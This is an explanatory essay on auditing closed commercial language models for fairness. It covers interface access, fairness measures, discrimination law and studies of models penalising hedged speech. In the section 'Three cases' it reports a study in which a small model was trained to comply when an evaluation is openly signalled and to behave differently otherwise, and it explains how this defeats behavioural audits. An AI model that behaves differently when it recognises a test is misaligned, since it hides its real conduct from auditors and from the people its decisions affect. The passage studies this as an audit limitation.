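# Auditing closed commercial language models for fairness

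## What a customer of a closed language model can see

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it and repeats. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable of these models and sell access to them. Such a company is called a *provider*. Its best models are usually *closed*, meaning that the provider keeps their weights on its own machines. The weights are the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. A *customer*, such as a bank or an employer, builds the model into its own product or decisions through an *interface* (an API) that lets it send text and receive the model's output.

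A fairness audit examines whether a model, or a decision based on one, treats people worse for something that should not count. Customers can look for some faults in a table of results, such as lower average scores for women. Other faults seem harder to detect. A model might give a statement less weight because the speaker began it with "I think", or it might be biased against a particular person across unrelated judgments. Some argue that customers of closed models cannot audit for such faults at all because they cannot look inside the model. Whether that is true depends partly on what providers give paying customers.

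### From a transcript to a score

Suppose an employer records its job interviews and sends each transcript to a closed model, asking it to rate the applicant from 1 to 5. Applicants who score 4 or 5 get a second interview. In one transcript, an applicant says of a project that ran late, "I think we could perhaps have caught it earlier."

The provider's software first splits the transcript into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. At this stage the employer sees its own text, and its bill later shows the number of tokens.

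The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer recomputes every token's list, taking into account the tokens before it. The employer can't see these intermediate numbers, called *activations*. They contain whatever the model has inferred about the applicant on the way to a score, which can include things nobody typed, such as a guess at the applicant's gender.

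From the last layer the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where z(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The *log-probability* of a token is the natural logarithm of p(i). Say the token "3" comes out at 0.40, "4" at 0.58 and "5" at 0.02, which gives log-probabilities of about −0.92, −0.54 and −3.91. The software then either draws a token at random in these proportions or takes the likeliest one. The employer receives a "4".

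The score alone can hide a change in the probabilities behind it. Suppose the employer deletes the hedges ("I think" and "perhaps") and sends the transcript again, and the probabilities are now 0.10 for "3", 0.80 for "4" and 0.10 for "5". The most likely answer is still 4, but the average score, weighted by probability, has risen from 3.62 to 4.00. An employer that receives log-probabilities can calculate this change from two requests. One that receives only the score has to send each version repeatedly and count the answers, and even after 100 repeats, its estimate of how often the hedged version gets a 3 has a standard error of about five percentage points. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about safety testing, where log-probabilities let an evaluator estimate a distribution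 directly instead of sampling it as in black-box testing.

Most current models also do something between reading the transcript and giving the score. They write out reasoning, a working text in which they go over the task before answering, and OpenAI puts its length at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. This complicates the picture, because the score now depends on the transcript and on the reasoning r together:

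P(score | transcript) = Σ P(r | transcript) × P(score | transcript, r),

with the sum running over every reasoning text the model might have written. A log-probability attached to the final "4" measures only the last factor, and only for the one text that the model happened to produce. If that text ends by settling on a 4, the probability of "4" will be close to 1, and any effect of the applicant's hesitant phrasing will have come in hundreds of tokens earlier. For a reasoning model, then, the working text would probably be worth more to an auditor than the log-probabilities of the score.

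### Levels of access

An auditor with *black-box access* can only send inputs and read outputs. The employer has this kind of access if it receives only the 4. *Grey-box access* adds some internal signals, such as the log-probabilities of "3" and "4" or a selection of activations. An auditor with *white-box access* can read and change the weights and activations, either directly or through a controlled service that keeps the weights on the provider's machines. The auditor could then search the activations for an inferred gender, remove it and see whether the output changes from 4 to 3.

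*Outside-the-box information* concerns what the auditor knows about the model rather than what the auditor can do to it. It includes documents, training data, logs and the provider's own test results. For example, the employer might want to know whether the people who rated answers during training marked down hesitant ones, or whether the provider has ever compared scores for hedged and plain versions of the same statement.

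These levels come from research on dangerous capabilities and fit fairness audits imperfectly. Charnock and colleagues would have providers disclose information about training data mostly on dual-use topics, while a fairness auditor would ask whose speech the data contain and who labelled it. They also count access to the raw reasoning text, to copies of the model from partway through training, and to copies without safety training as black-box access, because the evaluator still only reads outputs. By that standard, an ordinary customer has less black-box access than an outside safety evaluator might negotiate.

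### What the interfaces return in late 2026

OpenAI's interface reference, *Create chat completion*, lists a setting that returns log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, more than enough for five possible scores. Support varies by model, however, and the strongest models no longer support it. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove any request for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra do not accept. Cheaper models such as GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do accept it, but an employer that normally runs them with reasoning switched on would then be auditing a different procedure from the one that scores its applicants.

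Developers' reports suggest that OpenAI's models have not always returned log probabilities reliably, even where OpenAI allows them. In the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted a measure of confidence for classification labels got an empty list whenever the answer had to follow a fixed data format. An employer would ask for such a format if it wanted clean scores in a database. Users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, found that GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 failed with a server error when asked for two. These complaints concern older models, and at least one of the faults later went away on GPT-5.4.

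Anthropic runs a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call its Claude models. The Chinese edition of its documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probabilities field as always empty. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, adds that the layer silently ignores most fields it does not support. A test script written for OpenAI may therefore run without an error and collect no log-probabilities. The evidence on Google is thinner and comes from *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on its developer forum. Jiri_Podivin got an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a reply confirmed that Gemini did not yet support them through Google's own compatibility layer. The thread does not establish what Gemini's native interface returns.

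OpenAI gives no reason for its restriction in *Using GPT-6*. One plausible reason is secrecy, since outsiders can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from log-probabilities, as Charnock and colleagues note.

Some of the controls that make repeated testing cheap have gone too. Temperature sets how random the choice of token is, and a tester would normally turn it down to reduce noise. OpenAI no longer supports it when a GPT-6 model reasons, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave it out. Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects prefilled answers, where the tester writes the start of the reply ("Score:") and the model finishes it. OpenAI's newer models don't accept requests for several answers at once, so every repeat needs its own request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million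 output tokens. At those prices, running both versions of a 10,000-token transcript 100 times each, with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer per run, would cost about $40 before any discount for repeated input. An employer can afford that for one applicant but would have to budget for testing a few thousand.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets customers read the reasoning text. OpenAI returns a summary to customers who ask for one, in some cases only after they have verified their organisation. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning, and the interface hides them by default on Claude 5 and later models. Anthropic also sends the customer the full reasoning in encrypted form, to send back on later turns of the conversation, but the customer cannot read it. Several recent Claude models may refuse if the customer asks them to set out their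 internal reasoning in the answer, and the interface labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction".

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic says the purpose is "preventing misuse". OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives "safety" as the reason for withholding reasoning. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes its limits on reusing reasoning as a safeguard against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, adds that OpenAI feared that making the reasoning public would create pressure to clean it up in training, and that the model would then learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Hidden reasoning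 may therefore be a more candid record than public reasoning, but only the provider can consult it.

The same post criticizes the lack of a tool to check how faithful the summaries were. If a summary mentions that the applicant "sounded unsure", the employer has a lead worth following up with tests, but the absence of such a remark tells the employer very little, because a one-paragraph summary of several thousand tokens leaves out nearly everything.

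An audit also needs a model that stays the same. OpenAI sells fixed versions, called snapshots, that a customer can lock in to keep behaviour consistent. Older snapshots have a date in their names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI lists a single undated name for GPT-6 Astra. It has also deprecated a response field that helped customers notice changes in the systems that run a model. Snapshots are eventually withdrawn, and OpenAI will shut down that GPT-5 snapshot on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and as little as two weeks for previews, although its schedule shows only three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4.1. If a job applicant complains a year after being rejected, nobody outside OpenAI may be able to rerun the model that scored her, unless the employer is one of the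 customers who buy dedicated capacity from OpenAI past the shutdown date.

OpenAI is also ending fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's own examples. It closed fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and to inactive ones in July, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. GPT-6 Astra never supported it. OpenAI's timeline gives no reason for the change. Safety evaluators value fine-tuning because it can elicit behaviour that ordinary prompts do not, so auditors are losing one of the few grey-box tools that customers could buy.

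### Who audits, and who answers for the result

The provider can audit its own model with full access, including to the weights and training data. But it does not know what the employer counts as a good answer or whom the employer hired, and it has a commercial interest in a favorable result. The employer, as the customer, has the scores, the applicants' details and the outcomes. It can run as many tests as it will pay for, but only through the interface. In a *third-party audit*, the examiner is neither the provider nor the customer, and sees only what a contract or law requires others to disclose.

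*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches kinds of auditor to the access they typically have: white-box for an organisation's internal teams, grey-box for trusted third parties, grey- or white-box for regulators, and black-box for outside researchers and users. This seems to overstate third parties' access. Charnock and colleagues reviewed AI companies' published evaluation reports and found that external evaluators often get black-box access and little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The employer fits none of these categories, because its auditors are an internal team for the hiring decision but have only black-box access to the model that drives it.

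This is awkward for the employer, which turns applicants away and can be answerable for a discriminatory pattern in those decisions even if the pattern began in the provider's training. *From "Understanding Neurons" to Production-Ready Interpretability*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, likens the situation to that of an autonomous car whose operator, not the manufacturer, pays the ticket. The forum's automated screen rejected the post and it has no weight as evidence, but it clearly expresses the complaint that the deploying company is held responsible while closed interfaces hide the signals that would explain what went wrong.

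The employer can see somewhat more than the complaint implies. It controls much of the process from interview to rejection, including the transcription software, the wording of the scoring instruction and the cut-off at 4. Any of these could produce a gap between groups of applicants, and the employer can change them one at a time and check whether the gap closes. If the gap remains after all these changes, the model is the likely source. The employer can then rewrite its instruction again, switch providers or go back to human scorers, but it cannot find out through the interface whether the cause is the training data, the raters' preferences or something the model infers about the speaker.

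## Fairness in a model's outputs and fairness in its internal processing

How much an employer can learn about a model's fairness from its scores alone depends on the fairness property in question. Some are *output properties*, which depend only on what the model returns for a given set of inputs. Others are *internal properties*, which depend on how the model produces those outputs, for instance on whether it infers an applicant's gender and that inference influences the score.

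### Output properties

One common measure, which *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to language models that sort people into two classes, is the *demographic parity gap*. For the interview model, let f(x) be 1 if transcript x scores 4 or 5 and 0 otherwise, and let A mark the applicant's group. The gap is

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |,

where E is the average over the applicants in a group. If 38% of men and 30% of women get a second interview, Δ is 0.08. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, turn this into a pass mark by subtracting a tolerance η, so that the model complies if Δ − η ≤ 0. Nothing in the formula refers to the inside of the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, estimated the gap for small classifiers that they had trained themselves, and found that extra queries and computing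 power improved the estimates more than access to hidden layers did.

A gap of 0.08 does not show that the model treats women worse, because the women may have given different answers. A *paired test* holds the answers fixed. The auditor takes n transcripts, makes two versions of each that differ only in the feature under study, and averages the differences in score:

D = (1/n) × Σ [s(xᵢ′) − s(xᵢ)],

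where s is the score, xᵢ is transcript i and xᵢ′ is its altered version. If deleting the hedges raises scores by 0.2 on average, D is 0.2. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) applies the method to résumés, subtracting a model's salary estimate for the female version of a candidate from its estimate for the male version. Making two versions that really differ in one thing only is difficult. The same study recalculated its gap using only pairs with the same phrase about leadership, and again using only pairs in which the male version was no longer than the female one.

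The two measures can give different results. Suppose the model ignores gender but rates applicants lower for hedging, and the women in this pool hedge more than the men. Changing an applicant's gender in the transcript then has no effect, so D is zero, but Δ is above zero because women still get fewer second interviews.

Cen and Alur also list individual fairness, which caps the difference between two applicants' scores at a fixed multiple of the difference between the applicants. This definition is closer to a hesitant speaker's complaint, but to apply it, someone must first decide how different "we could have caught it" is from "I think we could perhaps have caught it".

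### Encoding, use and effect

The claim that a model "uses gender" runs together three questions, each of which needs its own test.

A model *encodes* gender if someone can recover gender from its activations. To test this, an auditor trains a *probe*, a small classifier, on the activations from transcripts where the applicant's gender is known, then checks how often it is right on new ones. Asking the model is a poor substitute because it may fail to report information it encodes. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), a probe scored 66.7% at sorting words into three levels of spoken emphasis from the activations of Qwen3.8 27B, but the model did not report that information when prompted. Correct answers are still evidence of encoding. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that open-weight models identified applicants' demographic groups from de-identified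 résumés about 76% of the time, so they must have encoded something about those groups.

A model *uses* gender if later steps of its computation depend on the encoded value. For example, it might use gender to work out that "she" in the twelfth sentence refers to the applicant and not to her manager. This use is harmless and need not change the score.

Does that use *change the output*? Here the auditor sets the encoded value by hand, leaves the text alone, and compares the scores:

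e(x) = s(x; gender set to male) − s(x; gender set to female).

A paired test changes the words of the transcript, which may also change everything the model infers from them. The internal test in principle changes only one quantity, but researchers often swap more. *It's How You Ask* (2026) takes prompts in two wordings, one associated with women and one with men, replaces a whole layer's activations for one wording with those for the other, and measures how much the output probabilities change. This locates the layers where the difference in wording matters, but it doesn't isolate gender from everything else the wording conveys.

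### Three cases

Suppose a probe reads gender from the activations almost perfectly, but setting gender to the opposite value never changes a score. It would be odd to call the model unfair just for encoding gender, since it has to do so to get pronouns right. Some researchers treat encoding a group and being biased about it as separable. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) examines whether ablation, which removes features from the activations, can eliminate a model's bias while preserving its ability to recognise demographic groups. Customers therefore don't need to find out everything a model encodes, which may be impossible for them, to judge whether it is fair.

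Biases that cancel each other out are harder to detect. Suppose the model takes 0.3 off women's scores for engineering jobs and adds 0.3 for sales jobs, and the employer tests equal numbers of each. The average D is zero. The employer can still find the problem by splitting the results by job, or by averaging the absolute differences and comparing the result with the ordinary variation between repeats of the same transcript. Biases can also differ in direction across tasks. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found almost no effect when they told models to answer a knowledge test as a man, a woman or a member of another group: only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant before correction for the number of tests. When the models graded a user's answers, every significant difference favoured women, even where the answer was wrong. When the models advised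 on salary, they often told women to ask for substantially less, so an average over all three tasks would have made little sense.

Biases can also cancel out within a single decision. The model might take 0.3 off a woman's score because it associates women with less technical depth, and add 0.3 because it associates them with conscientiousness. Paired tests on the final score would then show no difference for any applicant. The employer might uncover this by asking for separate marks on technical depth and conscientiousness, but it would have to guess which two qualities to ask about, and the request might change how the model processes the application.

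A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test causes a different kind of trouble. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies pairs of hypotheses about a model, θ₁ and θ₂, that predict the same test results,

P(test data | θ₁) = P(test data | θ₂),

and different behaviour elsewhere. Let θ₁ be a model that treats hesitant applicants fairly and θ₂ one that does so only when a batch of near-identical transcripts gives the test away. No amount of that testing can separate them. Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to diverge when the signal was only implicit, which shows that such models are possible and says little about how common they are. Cen and Alur count it as an advantage of auditing AI over auditing human recruiters that a model responds to an auditor exactly as it would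 in practice. With a model that recognises tests, the auditor loses that advantage, unless the test transcripts pass for real ones.

### The argument that customers cannot audit

The case against auditing from outside can be set out in four premises:

1. Some fairness properties lie in a model's processing.
2. The outputs a customer can collect do not settle whether those properties hold.
3. Activations and weights do settle it.
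4. Customers of closed models get only outputs.

Therefore, customers of closed models cannot audit those properties.

The conclusion follows from the first, second and fourth premises alone. If outputs don't settle the question and customers have only outputs, then customers can't settle it, whether or not activations would help. The complaint against providers depends on the third premise, that activations would help. Without that premise, customers are no worse off than anyone else, and opening the model would not solve their problem.

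Customers of closed models get little more than outputs. Log-probabilities on some cheaper models and summaries of reasoning text provide some extra information, but neither lets a customer change the gender a model has inferred and see how the score changes.

The claim that activations and weights settle these questions is much more doubtful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers showed social scenes to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and standard statistics found a response. In the AI counterpart, a probe on a language model with random weights could still predict better than chance whether a sentence from a film review was positive. A probe can therefore succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Ablation has the opposite weakness. If another pathway takes over the work of the one removed, the auditor sees no change and wrongly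 concludes that the feature did not matter. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks small enough to search thoroughly and reports many incompatible explanations that all pass strict causal tests. Commercial models are vastly larger, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that researchers still struggle to explain behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, which is how a reasoning model arrives at a score. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that activations and weights provide evidence that outputs cannot about what information a model uses.

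The second premise, about what outputs leave unsettled, is true or false depending on what the auditor wants to settle.

### Detecting, explaining and ruling out

"Cannot audit" may mean that the customer cannot *detect* a fault, cannot *explain* it, or cannot *rule it out*.

The argument mostly fails for detection. If a model's use of gender changes its scores, a paired test on the affected transcripts can catch it. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) goes further and estimates how much weight models put on qualifications and on demographics. It generated candidate profiles that state both, fitted the weights to the models' hiring decisions, and found that models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Tests of outputs still miss faults that cancel out within each decision, faults that disappear when the model is being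 tested, and faults on kinds of transcript that nobody thought to try.

Explaining a difference in scores requires more evidence than detecting it. Suppose deleting hedges raises scores by 0.2. The model may treat a hedge as a sign that the speaker doubts the facts, has low status, or is a woman. The employer can narrow this down by testing further pairs, for example with every other cue to gender removed, but several internal processes could produce the same scores. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions and do not necessarily show how to correct a fault. Internal access would help, though even then more than one explanation may fit the evidence.

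Ruling out a fault is hardest, partly for ordinary statistical reasons. Cen and Alur describe two ways to set up an audit: the auditor can presume that the model complies and look for evidence that Δ exceeds the tolerance η, or presume that it does not comply and look for evidence that Δ is within η. Suppose the employer tolerates a gap of 0.05 and estimates 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03. It has found no fault under the first presumption, but it has not cleared the model under the second, because the upper 95% limit, 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.03, is about 0.07. With the same estimate, it would need nearly three times as much data to bring that limit down to 0.05.

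With more data, an auditor can rule out one measured gap in one population at one time. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which develops a method for bounding such gaps with few queries, notes that its bounds are limited in the same way. No finite set of outputs can establish that gender never influences a score for any applicant. Evidence from the model's activations could make that claim more or less credible, but an auditor can run internal tests on only a finite set of transcripts too.

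### Unequal results and unequal reasons

Someone who thinks fairness concerns only outcomes will reject the first premise. On this view, an applicant has a complaint if she is denied an interview she should have had, but not merely because the model encoded her gender. This seems right if the model never uses that encoding, but it is less convincing if the model reaches equal totals by treating individuals differently.

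US discrimination law covers both problems. *Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that does not mention a protected characteristic produces unequal results without sound justification. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) gives the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the company could not show that the diploma was relevant to the job. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Outside the US, the corresponding terms are indirect and direct discrimination.

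Making a model's outputs fairer can make its internal processing less fair. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to give photographs of celebrities labels such as "attractive", with a penalty for any gap between men and women. As they raised the penalty, a probe could read gender from the last layer more accurately, reaching up to 98%. They then imitated the fairest networks with a sum of two scores, one for the label and one for gender. When they replaced each person's gender score with a typical value for the other gender, the decision changed for up to 30% of people, compared with about 7% when they retrained from a new random start. The networks had narrowed the gap by holding men and women to different standards. Lohaus and colleagues argue that this is disparate treatment and likely to be unlawful in many US settings,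 since employment law forbids different cut-off scores by sex. They made the swap in an imitation of the network, and old image classifiers differ greatly from GPT-6 Astra, but the experiment shows how a model can do well on Δ for reasons that the law may prohibit.

The law gives some support to the premise that processing matters, but that doesn't mean a claimant needs the model's activations. According to *Conscientious Classification* (2019), an auditor can establish disparate treatment by setting the protected attribute each way on representative examples and averaging the differences in output, which is a paired test. Salinas and colleagues say that their own audit, which swapped names, is not aimed at disparate treatment, because a name is only correlated with race. The disagreement is largely about what the auditor swaps. If changing "male" to "female" in an otherwise identical profile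 lowers the score, the outputs alone give fairly direct evidence that the model bases its score partly on gender. If changing the name lowers the score, the model may be reacting to race, class, or something else the name suggests. An employer's liability for disparate treatment may also depend on intent, and it is not obvious what an employer intends when a model it bought takes gender into account without the employer's knowledge.

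The distinction has become more important in the United States this year. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that employers' liability for disparate effects alone, without regard to likely intent, is unconstitutional (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026). The law firm Ogletree notes that the opinion is an executive-branch position and that disparate impact remains in the Civil Rights Act, which requires an employer to show that a practice is job-related and necessary once a claimant shows that it has such an effect. In October, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about admissions to selective middle schools in Maryland. The justices will consider whether a group that says a race-neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination (Balingit, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in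 middle school admissions*, 2026). A ruling that it need not would be hard to reconcile with the view that only outcomes count.

*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends applying disparate impact law to AI hiring tools. Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, notes that these tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. She would ask whether the tool measures what the job requires, which an employer can investigate by comparing the tool's scores with job performance. If enforcement moves from effects to intent, claimants will depend more on evidence of why a tool rejected someone, which is the hardest evidence to get through a closed interface.

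### Different duties for providers and customers

Another way to resist the first premise is to argue, as Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) do in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, that fairness is not intrinsic to a model and emerges only through its deployment and use. A general-purpose model has no single correct way to handle race or gender. Their example is a model "debiased" so thoroughly that it can no longer help find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from living in a house. Similarly, a model should use gender to choose the right pronouns in a letter but not to score an interview.

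They therefore give providers and customers different duties. Providers should study how their training decisions affect fairness, or release enough information for outsiders to do so, and should disclose which organisations use their models. Customers should disclose what they use the model for, whom it serves and how it personalises its answers, and should test it before and after deployment. This division seems sensible for outcomes, but it works less well for internal properties. Only the provider can test for those, and it may not know that anyone is using its model to score interviews.

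Disclosing who uses a model also matters to the people it is used to assess. Raman and colleagues warn that the same person may face repeated disadvantages in employment, education and housing when many organisations rely on one flawed model. Each organisation sees only its own decision, which may look like an ordinary rejection.

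## Discounting of hesitant speech

*Discounting of hesitant speech* means giving a statement less weight because it is phrased tentatively, beyond what the phrasing indicates about its truth. The fault is hard to measure because a hedge is sometimes good evidence of doubt. An applicant who says "I think we could perhaps have caught it earlier" probably talks that way everywhere, so a model that marks her down for it could do so wherever she encounters it.

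### When a hedge deserves less weight

Linguists have studied hedges since the 1970s. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) starts from George Lakoff's argument that hedges make statements "fuzzier" or "less fuzzy", and Bruce Fraser's view that speakers use them to show how far they commit themselves to a claim. The meaning of a hedge depends heavily on context. "I think", for example, can express real doubt, politeness or habit.

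To a listener, a hedge is evidence of error only if the speaker hedges more when wrong than when right:

odds(true | hedged) = odds(true) × P(hedge | true) / P(hedge | false).

Suppose an applicant's factual claims are right nine times in ten. If she hedges 20% of her true claims and 60% of her false ones, a hedge cuts the odds that a claim is true from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so a listener should have 75% confidence in it instead of 90%. If she says "I think" before half of her claims, whether true or false, her hedges are no reason to trust a claim less. A single transcript gives a model little evidence of which kind of speaker she is. In her remark about the late project, a flat "we could have caught it earlier" might be the less careful answer, because nobody can be certain what would have happened.

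If women hedge out of habit more than men do, a single discount for hedging is too large for women. A model could correct for this by discounting women's hedges less, but it would then be treating applicants differently by gender. Lohaus and colleagues studied image classifiers that also treated people differently by gender.

Models can also err by ignoring a hedge. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) had language models decide who could access a system. Their only evidence about an employee, Alice, was a stored note wrongly listing her as an administrator. When the note contained no hedge, all five models wrongly gave her access on 81% of requests. With "probably" in the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did so, while GPT-4o-mini still did on 40% of requests. GPT-5.4, which Kwon tested separately, also discounted "probably" completely. Discounting is right here because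 a wrong decision can do serious harm and the model can pass the request to someone else. "Reportedly" gave much less protection. Four of the five models treated it exactly like a flat statement, and only GPT-5.4 seldom granted access on hearsay.

Kwon also read the reasons three of the models gave for granting access when the evidence was hedged with "reportedly". Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the weak evidence in 18 of 19 cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model never did. Written reasons are an imperfect guide to what a model computed, but these suggest that the same decision can come from overlooking a hedge or from giving it too little weight.

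Hedges can disappear before the text reaches the deciding model. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, use a language model to condense conversations into stored facts, and both turned a casual, hedged remark about Alice into a confident record every time. An employer that summarises its transcripts before scoring them could lose an applicant's hedges in the same way. Paired tests of the scoring step alone would then measure a penalty that real applicants never face, and would miss how the summary changed their hedged statements.

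### Simulated job interviews

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the employer's situation. The researchers collected 100 software engineering interview questions and paired each with a hedged answer and a plain one, checking by hand that the two matched in content. In each simulated interview, a model rated answers to ten randomly chosen questions from 1 to 5, giving its reasons, and then decided whether the candidate should advance. The researchers ran 20 interviews in each style on each of seven models. All seven have downloadable weights, and they range in size from 1.5 billion parameters (a version of DeepSeek-R1) to 104 billion (Command R+).

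Every model rated hedged answers lower than plain ones. The averages were 2.610 for hedged answers and 3.276 for plain ones, and candidates who hedged were also less likely to advance without reservations. The abstract says the hedged ratings were 25.6% lower, but by these averages they were 20.3% lower. The researchers probably divided the gap of 0.666 by the hedged average, which gives 25.5%, instead of by the plain average. The gap was smallest for the DeepSeek model, at about 0.4, and largest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 1.30. For Phi-4, one table gives a gap of 1.03 and another 0.53, and only the smaller figure fits the overall average.

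A penalty of two-thirds of a point would matter a lot to an employer with a cut-off at 4. Some of it may be deserved, though, because the published examples are not perfectly matched. When asked about managing several projects, the hedging candidate says they try to prioritise by urgency and impact while keeping track of deadlines, but the confident one also mentions using task management tools. The researchers gave the models another pair as an example of answers that should get equal marks. In that pair, one candidate researched the company and learned about its expansion, while the other did "some research" and believes she "saw something" about it. Most interviewers would reasonably conclude that the second candidate knew less.

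Kharchenko and colleagues also examined the models' written reasons for 132 interviews. These included complaints of missing detail for 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 plain ones. The researchers take the similarity as a sign that the answers were equally detailed, but it would also be expected if the hedged answers were slightly less detailed. The comments on ability differ more. Llama 3.3 70B described the candidate as having at least a basic technical understanding in 7 of 11 plain interviews and only 2 of 11 hedged ones.

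Two of the attempts to remove the penalty are useful to a customer because they need only a change of prompt. Telling the models not to mark down hedging reduced the average gap from 0.666 to 0.596. Adding examples and a request to reason step by step reduced it to 0.516, although the gap grew for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to give both versions the same score and to produce similar activations for them, and report a gap of 0.228, a fall of 66%. That figure overstates the improvement because the new average leaves out two models they could not fine-tune, including Llama 3.3 70B with its gap of 1.30. The five models they did fine-tune started at an average of 0.551, so their gap fell by about 59%. Customers of closed models could not repeat this fine-tuning, and training a model to score every such pair equally would remove any justified discount along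 with the unjustified one.

### The gender gap in hedging

Kharchenko and colleagues present hedging as a marker of gender, so that penalizing hedges penalizes women. The difference is small in the job interview figures they cite from a 2020 thesis by Olof Arnell, where women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.32. In a 1,500-word transcript, that is about 33 hedges for women and 30 for men. As a rough illustration, suppose that 20 hedges per 1,000 words lower an applicant's score by the full 0.67 points and that the penalty is proportional to the number of hedges. The women's extra hedges would then lower their average score by about 0.06 points.

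The type of hedge may matter more than the total. Women in the same data used 10.95 hedging verbs per 1,000 words and men used 6.96, while men used slightly more adverbs and modal verbs, such as "might". A model that penalised "I think" but ignored "might" could produce a much larger gender gap than the totals imply. An employer can check for this by deleting one type of hedge at a time. The interview experiment didn't test this, because it only compared hedged answers with plain ones and didn't vary the candidate's gender.

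### Grading against a known answer

Auditors can rule out a justified discount for hesitancy by giving the model the correct answer, since it then doesn't need to use a response's confidence as evidence of correctness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did this with a benchmark called EMBER. Models used a reference answer to judge whether a response to a factual question was correct. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to some of the responses.

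GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct responses when they were stated plainly and 73.7% when they were hedged. On the same set, acceptance by GPT-4-turbo, an older model from the same provider, rose from 86.5% to 88.5%. Llama 3 8B fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while the 70-billion-parameter version fell by only three points. Human graders, working on a smaller sample, were right 87.3% of the time on plain responses and 87.0% on hedged ones.

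For GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, this is stronger evidence of unjustified discounting than the interview study provides, but it concerns short factual responses written by other models, not people talking about their work. All these graders are now at least two years old. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo differed, so a result for one model may not hold for another, even one from the same provider.

### Patients who sound unsure

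In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote patients' messages in nine ways, one of which made the patient sound uncertain, and asked four models, including GPT-4, for medical advice. They compared the changes in advice with those that occur when a model answers the same message again. Uncertain wording changed the advice on whether to manage the problem at home more often than repetition did, by 9.8 percentage points. It also changed the advice from further care to home care more often than repetition did, by 3.0 points.

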